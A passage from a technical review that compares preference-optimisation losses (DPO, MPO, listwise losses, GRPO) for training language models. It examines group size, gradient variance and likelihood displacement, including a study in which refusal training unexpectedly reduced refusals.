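| DPO on all pairs | 14.9 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| One success against the rest | 15.2 | 10.1 | 17.3 | 15.9 |
| MPO | 18.4 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Weighted MPO | 20.3 | 12.8 | 20.1 | 18.5 |

The third row uses the MPO loss but counts only the highest-rated response as a success. If the ratings are 9, 8, 3 and 2, training pushes down the response rated 8 along with the two poor ones. Ordinary MPO splits the responses at their average rating, here 5.5, so the 8 counts as a success. On Mistral, splitting at the average raised the AlpacaEval result from 15.2 to 18.4 with the same loss and responses. Adding failures to a group may not help if some of them are good answers. A maths checker avoids this problem because it can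 mark any number of solutions correct.

DPO on all pairs has a similar weakness. Gupta and colleagues formed every possible pair, so four responses give six pairs. With ratings of 9, 8, 3 and 2, four pairs compare a success with a failure, and the other two compare the 9 with the 8 and the 3 with the 2. Every pair has the same weight at the start of training. The 9 wins all three of its comparisons, while the 8 wins two and loses one, so the net upward push on the 8 is only a third as strong. The 3 gets an upward push from its comparison with the 2, although its net push is downwards.

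Leng and colleagues' All-Pairs loss only compares successes with failures. For eight successes and eight failures, it uses 64 pairs instead of the 120 that Gupta and colleagues' method would use, and at the start of training it pushes all the successes up equally. This difference might explain why training on all pairs worked in one paper and failed in the other.

It is probably not the whole explanation, though. Liu and colleagues also compared good responses with each other, using every pair with different labels from lists of eight, and DPO still benefited from having more than two responses per prompt. (They mention 64 pairs, but a list of eight has only 28 distinct pairs.) Their labels may have separated responses of similar quality better, because each one averaged a reward model's comparisons across the whole list.

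The number of updates could also matter. Gupta and colleagues treated the pairs as a larger dataset, which would mean up to six times as many updates in one pass at the same batch size. They used the same learning rate for all methods, so the model given these pairs may have been overtrained on the same responses. All-Pairs instead averages a group's pairs into one loss. Leng and colleagues also added the likelihood term, without which All-Pairs did no better than DPO in their offline runs. No experiment has separated these explanations.

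MPO's lead over DPO in the table is also uncertain. On AlpacaEval, it is 1.8 points for Mistral and 1.5 for Llama, but other AlpacaEval results in the paper have standard errors of about 1.3 to 1.5 points. On Arena-Hard, MPO is 0.5 points ahead on one model and 0.1 points behind on the other.

DPO's results also vary between papers. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a pairwise loss of the same name, reports DPO scores of 15.1 for Mistral and 18.2 for Llama in a very similar experiment, while Gupta and colleagues obtained 16.6 and 16.9. These differences are nearly as large as MPO's lead, and *SimPO*'s DPO result for Llama almost equals MPO's 18.4.

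The SimPO loss scored 21.5 and 22.0, higher than either version of MPO. Gupta and colleagues left these results out of their offline table, although they copied several other baselines from the same paper. SimPO uses no reference model, divides log-probabilities by length and requires a minimum margin. Its results therefore show that other changes to the loss can matter at least as much as using more responses, but not that pairs are better than groups. Gupta and colleagues also built a group version of SimPO and reported that it beat the original on two instruction-tuned models.

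### Baselines copied from another paper

MPO's largest reported advantage comes from a different experiment, in which instruction-tuned models trained on their own responses. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MPO reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 49.0%, compared with 40.3% for DPO. On Mistral, the rates were 28.2% for MPO and 26.8% for DPO. Gupta and colleagues copied the DPO results from *SimPO* instead of running DPO themselves.

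Both experiments generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt but used different reward models to score them. The DPO runs in *SimPO* used PairRM and trained on the best and worst responses. Gupta and colleagues used Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and trained on the top two and bottom two. They also sampled at a temperature of 1.0, compared with 0.8 in *SimPO*.

These differences could account for much of the 8.7-point gap on Llama. *SimPO* reports in a footnote that results improved significantly after switching from PairRM to a stronger reward model. Xiao and colleagues later came close to MPO's result with the same Llama model, reaching 48.2% by choosing a better single pair. On Mistral, the copied table also leaves out SimPO's 32.1%, which is higher than MPO's 28.2%.

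Gupta and colleagues' other runs on Llama provide better evidence for groups. MPO is the same as DPO with two responses per prompt, and its results improved steadily as the number of responses rose to eight.

### More outputs or a joint loss?

When a group beats a pair, the reason may be the extra outputs rather than the joint loss. All-Pairs only averages DPO losses, yet it had the highest overall average on both Olmo models, so its benefit seems to come mainly from using more outputs, which a pairwise loss can also do.

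Liu and colleagues tested this more directly in 2024 by giving every method the same lists of eight responses. They trained T5-large (770 million parameters) to summarise Reddit posts and to act as a helpful assistant. A larger model, PaLM 2, compared the outputs with reference answers. The table gives the win rates, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±1 point.

| Loss | Summaries | Dialogues |
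|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 67.1 | 44.8 |
| Full ranking (list MLE) | 67.1 | 43.3 |
| Matching target shares | 58.6 | 28.9 |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3 | 47.9 |

Two of the three listwise losses did no better than DPO trained on all pairs, and the loss that matches target shares did much worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that this loss suits lists in which only a few items have positive labels. Here, all eight responses came from the same model and were reasonably good.

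LiPO-λ did best, but its lead over DPO is clear only for dialogues, because the confidence intervals overlap for summaries. Its summaries did better with human raters than with PaLM 2 as the judge. The human raters chose LiPO-λ's summary as the best of three 40% of the time, DPO's 19% and the full-ranking method's 16%. For dialogues, the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%.

When PaLM 2 judged outputs from an 11-billion-parameter model, LiPO-λ led DPO by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogues, but the intervals overlapped in both cases. Liu and colleagues also trained on OpenAssistant, a dataset of responses ranked by people. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons and DPO won 25.5%, a difference of only two or three answers across 155 test prompts.

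LiPO-λ's loss is a weighted sum of DPO losses over pairs, so its results support weighting pairs better but don't show that pairwise comparison is inadequate.

Using more outputs also makes training take more compute. Leng and colleagues gave every method the same number of updates, with 128 tasks in each. Over a full offline run, DPO processed about 290,000 outputs and a loss on groups of 16 processed about 2.3 million. The group losses also needed an extra forward pass to save memory. On the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, groups of eight gave nearly the same results with half the compute, but still used four times as many outputs as DPO.

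Whether the comparison is fair depends on which resource is limited. If the outputs already exist, or if generating them takes most of the resources, the comparison is reasonable, because DPO leaves most of them unused. If training time is the limit, DPO should get an equal amount. For example, it could make eight passes through the tasks and draw a new pair from each group every time. Leng and colleagues did not try this. Their random-pair run on the 7-billion-parameter model did best at update 1,100 of 1,139, so further training might have helped.

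*DGPO* (2026) doesn't settle the question either. It reports average accuracy gains of up to 3.6% for a group method for maths that compares three preferred solutions with three rejected ones. But the rejected solutions are generally correct answers to a reversed version of the question, such as one that gives the average and asks for the total when the original asked for the average. The method also trains a small extra network to judge whether a solution fits its question, and adds further terms to the loss. Any of these changes could have contributed to the gains.

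Gupta and colleagues compared MPO and DPO in two tests, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. In the first, MPO trained on a quarter of the data with four responses per prompt, and DPO trained on half with two, so both methods processed about the same number of outputs. MPO scored higher on AlpacaEval 2. In the second, both methods had the same training time, and MPO was ahead at every point they measured. This is the best evidence that groups justify their extra responses per prompt, but it comes from one model and one benchmark, with labels from ratings rather than a right-or-wrong checker.

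## Is the training signal less noisy with more outputs per task?

Each update uses a gradient computed from a small sample of tasks and outputs, and a different sample would produce a different gradient. The variance of the gradient is its average squared distance from its mean. When the variance is high, successive updates partly cancel each other, and training may need more updates or a lower learning rate.

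The training signal is noisy because the tasks in each batch and the model's outputs for them are sampled at random. DPO on random pairs adds more noise because it also picks one success and one failure at random from each group of outputs. Including more outputs per task in the loss reduces the noise from sampling outputs and choosing pairs, but not the noise from sampling tasks. Researchers who seem to disagree about large groups mostly differ in whether smaller groups allow more tasks per batch.

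### Averaging over every pair

Leng and colleagues give a short proof that All-Pairs is no noisier than DPO on random pairs. Take a group that the model has already generated. DPO draws one success s and one failure f at random and uses the gradient of that pair's loss, g_pair. All-Pairs averages the same gradient over every success-failure pair. Each pair has an equal chance of selection, so the All-Pairs gradient is the conditional expectation of the random-pair gradient:

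g_all = E[g_pair | group].

Both gradients therefore have the same overall mean, μ, and their variances are related by

E‖g_pair − μ‖² = E‖g_all − μ‖² + E‖g_pair − g_all‖².

The cross term is zero because g_pair − g_all averages to zero within every group. For the same reason, averaging over all pairs does not change the mean. It also cannot raise the variance, because the last term cannot be negative. Statisticians call this Rao–Blackwellization.

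The reduction is easiest to calculate at the start of training, when every score is zero. The pairwise gradient is then −(β/2)·[g(s) − g(f)], where g(y) = ∇log p(y) is the direction that makes output y more likely. All-Pairs replaces g(s) and g(f) with their means over the successes and the failures. If, for a given task, g has the same variance V among successes as among failures, the difference for one pair has variance 2V. In the running example of three successes and five failures, the difference between the means has variance V/3 + V/5, or 0.53V, which is 27% of the variance for one pair. Averaging over fifteen independent pairs would reduce it to 7%, but these fifteen pairs reuse the same eight outputs.

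The proof covers only All-Pairs, because Margin, Softmax and MPO do not have the same average gradient as DPO. But at the start of training, all four losses update the model in the same direction for a given group, from the mean of the failures towards the mean of the successes, and differ only in the size of the update. The early reduction in noise within each task should therefore apply to all four.

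### What the training runs show

Leng and colleagues also recorded the gradient norm while training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with beta at 2. The norm was smaller and steadier with All-Pairs than with DPO, with fewer large spikes. Leng and colleagues acknowledge that this does not measure variance directly. The average squared norm is the variance plus the squared norm of the mean gradient, so a smaller mean gradient would also lower it. That may have happened here, because all four group losses reached larger margins than DPO, and DPO-style losses produce smaller gradients as the margin grows. The reduction in large spikes is harder to explain this way.

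On the same model, results for most of the group losses improved as the group grew from 2 to 8 outputs, then rose only marginally or fell slightly at 16. The variance calculation predicts this kind of flattening. In a balanced group of G outputs, the noise within a task is 4V/G, so increasing the group from 2 to 8 outputs removes three quarters of the noise, while increasing it from 8 to 16 removes only another eighth of the original amount.

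Leng and colleagues suggest that larger groups may also add noise. If so, the noise probably comes from the labels, because enlarging a group adds responses from nearer the middle of the reward ranking, where labels are less reliable.

Gupta and colleagues tested MPO with at most eight responses per prompt, the size where the Olmo results flatten, so their steady gains don't show whether larger groups would help. They also prove a bound on "alignment bias", the gap between the qualities a model learns from n successes and those of acceptable responses in general. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many successes. The proof assumes independent samples, but their main experiment on models' own responses used only the best and worst responses.

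### GRPO as a contrast between two averages

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes Two*, dispute that large groups are necessary. They studied GRPO, which gives each output the weight

A(y) = (r(y) − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

With rewards of 1 and 0, the running example has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484. Each success gets a weight of 1.29 and each failure a weight of −0.77. The three positive weights add up to 3.87, and the five negative ones add up to −3.87.

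GRPO averages A(y)·g(y) over the group. All successes have the same weight and so do all failures, which means that the average simplifies to

update = d · [mean g(s) − mean g(f)], where d = √(n_s · n_f) / G.

Here n_s and n_f are the numbers of successes and failures, and d is again the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that this holds exactly for any group with at least one success and one failure. The result describes the first update after sampling, before GRPO's limits on large changes take effect, and leaves out any penalty for drifting from the reference model. The push is strongest for an even split, where d is 0.5, and weaker when only one of eight attempts succeeds, where d is 0.33.

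The four listwise losses also start in this direction. Wu and colleagues conclude that GRPO is "secretly DPO", but they count any loss as contrastive if its gradient makes successes more likely and failures less likely, whatever the coefficients. GRPO lacks DPO's push factor, so an error's influence fades only as the model stops producing it, not as the margin grows.

### Does subtracting the failures reduce noise?

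Wu and colleagues explain GRPO's success by the method of control variates, which steadies one noisy quantity by subtracting another that fluctuates with it. If c times a failure's gradient is subtracted from a success's gradient, the variance is

Var(g(s) − c·g(f)) = Var(g(s)) + c²·Var(g(f)) − 2c·Cov(g(s), g(f)).

When the two gradients are positively correlated, a small enough c lowers the variance. The best c reduces the variance to (1 − ρ²)·Var(g(s)), where ρ is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 would leave 36% of the original variance. Wu and colleagues expect a substantial correlation because the same model writes both outputs for the same question.

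GRPO, however, fixes c at 1. If the two gradients have equal variance, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ)·Var(g(s)), so subtracting reduces variance only when ρ is above 0.5. Wu and colleagues do not report a measured ρ, and there is reason to doubt it is that high. The model generates its outputs for each task independently, so any correlation can come only from differences between tasks.

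A standard argument from reinforcement learning leads to a similar conclusion without assuming any correlation. If training weights each output's gradient by its reward, only the successes contribute. Subtracting the task's average reward from every weight makes the failures contribute too. This doesn't change the expected update, because g(y) averages to zero over the model's output distribution. But if successes and failures have gradients of similar size, the subtraction multiplies the mean squared size of each output's contribution by 1 − p, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. When p is 3/8, the mean squared size falls by three eighths.

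The weights in a GRPO group sum to zero, so any component that all the gradients share drops out of the update. In *SALT*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) see this as a reason why larger groups stop helping. They increased the group size from 2 to 256 and tracked an effective sample size, defined as the squared length of the summed updates divided by the sum of their squared lengths. It would equal the number of outputs if every update pointed the same way, but it levelled off as the group grew.

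Losing the shared component does no harm in itself, because that component cannot distinguish successes from failures. But extra outputs add little when they are nearly alike. The model learns little more from five failures that repeat one sign error in almost the same words than it would from one of them.

### Two outputs instead of sixteen

The control-variate argument requires only one success and one failure, so Wu and colleagues tested GRPO with two outputs per task, which they call 2-GRPO. If one output succeeds and the other fails, the success gets a weight of 1 and the failure gets −1. If both succeed or both fail, the weights are zero.

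The comparison of 2-GRPO with 16-GRPO used three small models: Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math with 7 billion, and DS-1.5B, which learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. Training made ten passes through about 7,500 maths problems from either the MATH or the DAPO-Math collection. In each pass, 16-GRPO generated 16 outputs per problem, for a total of 1.2 million, and 2-GRPO generated two, for a total of 150,000. The table shows single-attempt accuracy averaged over five maths tests.

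| Model and training problems | Before training | 2-GRPO | 16-GRPO | Hours, 2-GRPO | Hours, 16-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| DS-1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 7.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 3.6 | 17.7 |

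Wu and colleagues report that 2-GRPO retained 98.1% of 16-GRPO's average performance with 12.5% of the outputs and 21% of the training time. On single-attempt accuracy alone, it retained about 97%. Both percentages include what the models could already do before training. 2-GRPO achieved about 94% of 16-GRPO's improvement over the starting models, which is still very good for an eighth of the outputs.

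The main exception is DS-1.5B on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. Its pass@32, the share of questions solved at least once in 32 attempts, rose from 42.8 before training to 56.4 with 16-GRPO but only to 46.8 with 2-GRPO. The gap of 9.6 points is about three questions and could be chance, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on MATH showed the opposite, with 38.9 for 2-GRPO and 34.2 for 16-GRPO. But small groups are least likely to provide a contrast on hard problems, so a loss on this test would not be surprising.

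The experiment changed more than the group size. Both versions used 512 outputs per update, which came from 32 tasks with 16-GRPO and 256 with 2-GRPO. As a result, 2-GRPO made an eighth as many updates, and Wu and colleagues raised its learning rate eightfold to compensate. The table also compares the runs only at their end. 16-GRPO may have come close to its final accuracy long before it had generated all 1.2 million outputs. If so, stopping it early would have saved much of the same time.

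In a further test on MATH, Wu and colleagues ran a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, using groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16. All four sizes followed similar curves, although accuracy on the training problems rose with the total number of outputs. Groups of 4 and 8 had slightly larger gaps between training and test results than groups of 2.

### When every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

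Like the listwise losses, GRPO gets no signal from a group whose attempts all succeed or all fail, because each reward then equals the group's average. When all the attempts succeed, only a likelihood term can use the group, by training the model to imitate them.

With independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, all G succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

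1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate, p | G = 2 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 18% | 57% | 81% |
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 15% |

The same 16 outputs could instead be spread over eight tasks. At a success rate of 10%, eight groups of two produce 1.4 mixed groups on average, whereas one group of 16 produces 0.8. Small groups therefore let more tasks influence the update, but they waste most of the failures, because a failure counts only if another output in its group succeeds. The chance of that is 10% in a group of two and 79% in a group of 16. If the aim is to remove a known error, most examples of it on hard tasks would have no effect in small groups.

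Wu and colleagues answer the concern about hard tasks by proving that eight rounds of two attempts are at least as likely to include a success as one round of sixteen, provided that the model does not get worse between rounds. The proof assumes the same total number of attempts at each task, but in their experiment 2-GRPO made 20 attempts at each problem over the ten passes and 16-GRPO made 160. If the success rate on a problem stayed at 1%, 2-GRPO would have an 18% chance of ever finding a solution and 16-GRPO would have an 80% chance.

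Uninformative groups are common. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, which has 215,608 problems with results from 64 attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated that 44% of groups would be uninformative at a group size of 8, 32% at 16 and 17% at 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. The model solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none, and Bay and Yearick treat these as uninformative at any group size. Some of them would presumably produce a mixed group with enough attempts, since the model might still solve a problem after failing it 64 times.

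Group size also changes how strongly GRPO trains on hard tasks relative to easier ones, apart from any effect on noise. Bay and Yearick calculate the average update for a task with success rate p in a simplified model with one parameter per task. The update is p(1 − p) for groups of two and approaches √(p(1 − p)) as groups grow. With groups of two, a task with a 50% success rate therefore gets half the update it would get with large groups, but a task with a 5% success rate gets only 22%. Raising the learning rate scales both updates equally, so the harder task remains at a disadvantage. To reach 95% of the large-group update, the easier task needs 11 outputs and the harder one needs 69. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that 2-GRPO weights tasks differently and say it is an open question whether this helps or hurts.

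One remedy is to replace uninformative groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and samples again until the batch contains only mixed groups. When Wu and colleagues added resampling to 2-GRPO, it outperformed 16-GRPO in a longer run on MATH and still took less time. However, resampling required 3.5 times as many outputs in Bay and Yearick's simulation, which used groups of eight.

Another remedy is to give harder tasks more attempts. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct needed at least eight attempts to get its first correct answer on more than 28% of the MATH training problems. In the paper's example, the model first solves one problem on its second attempt and another on its tenth. Giving each problem eight attempts produces one group with both successes and failures,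 while giving the easier problem four and the harder one twelve produces two such groups. The paper's method uses the results so far to choose which problem to attempt next. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method that predicts each task's success rate in advance, then divides a fixed number of outputs among the tasks to minimise the variance of the gradient. It also sets a minimum for every task, because very few attempts are unlikely to include both a success and a failure.

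### What each side holds fixed

Leng and colleagues kept the tasks fixed at 128 per offline update, whether each contributed 2 outputs or 16. Wu and colleagues fixed the number of outputs per update at 512, so smaller groups made room for more tasks. If Q is the number of tasks in a batch, T the variance between tasks and W the variance that each output contributes within a task, then for mixed groups the variance of the whole batch's gradient is roughly

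T/Q + W/(Q·G).

With Q fixed, a larger G reduces the noise within tasks until only T/Q is left. With the total Q·G fixed, the second term stays the same, and a larger G increases the first because there are fewer tasks. Suppose that T equals V and every group is balanced, so that W is 4V:

| Batch | Total outputs | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tasks, 2 outputs each | 256 | 100% |
| 128 tasks, 16 outputs each | 2,048 | 42% |
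| 1,024 tasks, 2 outputs each | 2,048 | 12.5% |

Adding outputs to the same 128 tasks cuts the variance by more than half, as Leng and colleagues' argument implies. Using the same number of additional outputs on new tasks cuts it much further, as Wu and colleagues' argument implies. The two results are compatible, and the variance argument for All-Pairs doesn't justify generating many outputs per task when the same number could be generated on new tasks.

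The calculation makes groups of two look better than they are, since it assumes that each contains one success and one failure. It also ignores the error in estimating a task's average reward from very few outputs. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a way to include this error by showing that GRPO's gradient is a U-statistic, a type of average over all small combinations of items in a sample. The combinations here are pairs of outputs, which makes GRPO closely related to All-Pairs. Building on this, *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the best group size for a fixed total number of outputs, and this size is neither very small nor very large. It varies between runs because it depends on a ratio of variances that has to be estimated for the model and tasks in question.

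*AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) objects that a group of G outputs contains on the order of G² comparisons, which GRPO reduces to G weights. With right-or-wrong rewards, this reduction loses less information than those counts suggest. At the start of training, averaging all 64 success-failure pairs in a group of eight successes and eight failures gives exactly the same gradient as averaging eight pairs that use each output once. Separate comparisons become useful later, when the scores differ and a pairwise loss can concentrate on failures that still score higher than successes.

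Compute also affects the choice. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) presents a theoretical bound that strongly favours more tasks over more outputs per task if every output takes the same compute. But a model processes a prompt only once, however many answers it writes, so long prompts with short answers justify more outputs per task. Maths problems usually have short prompts and long solutions, which favours more tasks. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) adds a third option, which is to use the same number of outputs for more training updates. Wu and colleagues' two versions also differed in the number of updates, so their results do not isolate the trade-off between tasks and outputs per task.

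The equal-output comparison by Gupta and colleagues favoured more responses per prompt over more prompts, the reverse of what the table would suggest, so variance is not the only factor. Their responses already existed and had ratings, so every prompt could supply a contrast without further sampling, and a larger group only added training time. In online training, each extra output must first be generated, and for tasks of medium difficulty it may be more useful to generate one for another task instead.

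## Why can training make successful outputs less likely, and what prevents it?

Training can also make successful outputs less likely than they were before, even as the loss falls steadily and the margin between successes and failures grows. DPO and the listwise losses allow this, largely regardless of noise, because they depend only on differences between scores.

### The same loss at a lower level

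Suppose a success scores 0 and a failure scores −3. The margin is 3 and the DPO loss is 0.05. If both scores drop by 2, to −2 and −5, the margin is still 3, so the loss doesn't change. With beta at 0.5, a score of −2 means the success's log-probability is 4 lower than under the reference model, which makes the model about 55 times less likely to produce it. In a 400-token solution, this happens if the probability of each token falls by only 1%.

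The group losses share this flaw, because a constant c added to every score in a group cancels out:

- In Margin, both averages rise by c, so their difference stays the same.
- In All-Pairs, every difference u(s) − u(f) stays the same.
- In Softmax, F grows by a factor of exp(c), so log F rises by c, and so does u(s).
- In MPO, S and F both grow by a factor of exp(c), which cancels in S/(S + F).
- In InfoNCA, the same factor cancels in every model share m(y), and the target shares depend only on the rewards.

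Adding more outputs doesn't help, because a shift they all share cancels whatever the size of the group.

### How a success loses probability

Each of these losses pushes up the probability of every successful output, but still allows that probability to fall. The fall happens because all outputs share the model's parameters, so a change that makes a failure less likely can also make a success less likely.

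As before, let g(y) = ∇log p(y) be the direction that makes output y more likely. A small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

success: ‖g(s)‖² − g(s)·g(f),

failure: g(s)·g(f) − ‖g(f)‖².

The success becomes less likely when g(s)·g(f) is larger than ‖g(s)‖². For example, if ‖g(s)‖² is 4, g(s)·g(f) is 5 and ‖g(f)‖² is 9, the success changes by −1 and the failure by −4, so the margin grows by 3 even though both outputs become less likely.

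All-Pairs has the same average gradient as DPO on random pairs. Starting from the same model, one step of either method therefore changes each success's log-probability by the same amount on average. Using the whole group makes this change less noisy but doesn't reverse it.

Maths is particularly prone to the problem because a correct and an incorrect solution can differ by a single token. *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces the danger to the logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into token probabilities. DPO's push factor, σ(u(f) − u(s)), scales the whole update. Apart from this factor, the push on a token's logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it shrinks as training raises p and grows as training lowers p. Only the push factor slows the fall in a failed output's probability, and it stays high when the margin is small.

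In an example from Mao and colleagues, the correct token has a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05, and the two solutions are otherwise identical. The log-probabilities differ by 2.8 (they give 1.2, using base 10). If the reference model gave the two tokens equal probability, a beta of 0.1 makes the margin 0.28 and the push factor 0.43, down from an initial 0.50. DPO therefore keeps pushing almost as hard as at the start, although the model already strongly prefers the correct token.

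### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so when both outputs in a pair become less likely, some other output must become more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the preferred output's probability "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good outputs, such as the same solution in different words, but they call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

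They demonstrated the bad case with one-word answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They first trained the model to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred answer | Some of the answers that gained |
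|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | yes, and Yes after a space |

When the preferred and rejected answers had similar meanings, the opposite answer often became more likely. This happens because each token's logit is the dot product of its own vector and a vector representing the text so far, and DPO moves the text vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preferred token No is (1, 1), the rejected token Never is (2, 0) and Yes is (−2, 1), where the first number measures negation. No minus Never is (−1, 1), which points away from negation. Moving the text vector in this direction changes the logits of Yes, No and Never in proportion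 to 3, 0 and −2, so Yes gains most. DPO also adjusts the tokens' own vectors, which favours No, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let H(y) be the sum of the text vectors at every position in output y. The score is then

CHES = H(s)·H(f) − ‖H(s)‖².

The CHES score has the same form as the condition for a successful output to become less likely, but it uses text vectors in place of gradients and needs only a forward pass through the model. In an experiment, the pairs in UltraFeedback were ranked by CHES score, and sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking were used for training. The preferred responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring set. The number of edits needed to turn one response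 into the other did not predict the losses.

#### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

The same researchers then tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. When both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. DPO on these pairs reduced Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts.

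On more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Most DPO updates therefore made one refusal less likely in favour of another, much as DPO had made "Never" less likely in favour of "No". Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of non-refusals, also lowered the refusal rates.

Splitting outputs into successes and failures would have avoided these comparisons, because two refusals would both be successes and none of the split-based losses compares successes with each other. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence against forcing a ranking on equally acceptable outputs. Training on a correct split can still make successes less likely, because a right and a wrong maths solution may be nearly identical.

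#### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another way training can shift probability between tokens, called the squeezing effect. When training pushes down one token, each other token's logit rises in proportion to that token's current probability. The most likely token therefore gains the most probability, and less likely ones can lose some.

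Suppose the next token can be A, B, C or D. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 on the logits when it pushes down the unlikely token D and, from the same starting point, when it pushes down the likely token A.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| C | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

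A gains ten percentage points, and almost all of them come from B and C because D had a probability of only 1%. If B and C began two other correct solutions, both solutions would now be less likely. Lowering A's probability would instead make every alternative more likely.

This helps explain why Zhu and colleagues could train on failures alone without harm. Their model had just generated those failures, so most of the tokens it learned to avoid were fairly likely. Offline failures often contain tokens that the trained model would rarely choose, and Ren and Sutherland give this as one reason online DPO tends to work better. In their offline runs, none of the responses they tracked became more likely during DPO, not even variations on the preferred ones. They suggest that the probability went to whatever the model already favoured, which might make it repeat the same phrases.

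When both answers in a pair are one word long, pushing the success up lowers the other logits by exactly as much as pushing the failure down raises them, so the squeezing cancels. The training failures in Razin and colleagues' one-word experiments must therefore come from the shared vectors. The cancellation also holds at the first token of a whole group, because the gradient coefficients sum to zero. Once the outputs diverge, however, the later tokens of a failed output follow text that no successful output contains, so nothing balances the push against them.

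None of the losses protects against squeezing, because they all treat common and rare failures alike at the start of training. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, finds that DPO's push factor often fails to stop the push on "easy negatives", failures the model already separates well from successes. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO and proposes a score for finding harmful tokens before each update.

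### Groups without the likelihood term

Leng and colleagues also trained their two smaller offline models without the likelihood term, with beta set to 2. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model averaged 39.0 on the benchmarks before training, and the table shows its later averages.

| Loss | Without the term, best checkpoint | Without the term, end of training | With the term, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
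| DPO, random pair | 45.8 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| Margin | 42.2 | 2.1 | 47.8 |
| MPO | 42.7 | 4.5 | 51.2 |
| Softmax | 46.1 | 8.8 | 50.0 |
| All-Pairs | 45.7 | 11.3 | 52.0 |

All four group losses improved the model for the first 200 or 300 updates, then made it much worse. By the end of training, the Margin model scored zero on thirteen of the fifteen benchmarks, while DPO on one random pair kept nearly all of its gain. Gemma scored 27.9 before training, 24.1 after DPO, and between 8.6 and 17.5 after training with the group losses.

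Training on groups was therefore less stable here than training on single pairs, although its gradients should be less noisy. This is possibly because it moved the model further in the same number of updates, as its larger margins in the runs with the likelihood term suggest.

Squeezing may also have contributed. Margin, which keeps pushing down failures just as hard after they have become very unlikely, ended lowest on both models. But squeezing alone would not predict the full order, because All-Pairs ended highest on both, slightly above Softmax and MPO, which concentrate more on the high-scoring failures.

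Leng and colleagues also tracked the scores of successful outputs on the Olmo model. Without the likelihood term, these scores fell sharply under all four group losses, and adding the term largely prevented the fall. They did not plot these scores for DPO, so their results don't show whether the scores fell less under DPO or whether the fall did less harm to the model's performance.

Online training on maths problems was less sensitive to the missing term:

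| Loss | Without the term | With the term |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| All-Pairs | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| Margin | 46.6 | 47.6 |
| MPO | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Softmax | 44.1 | 47.3 |

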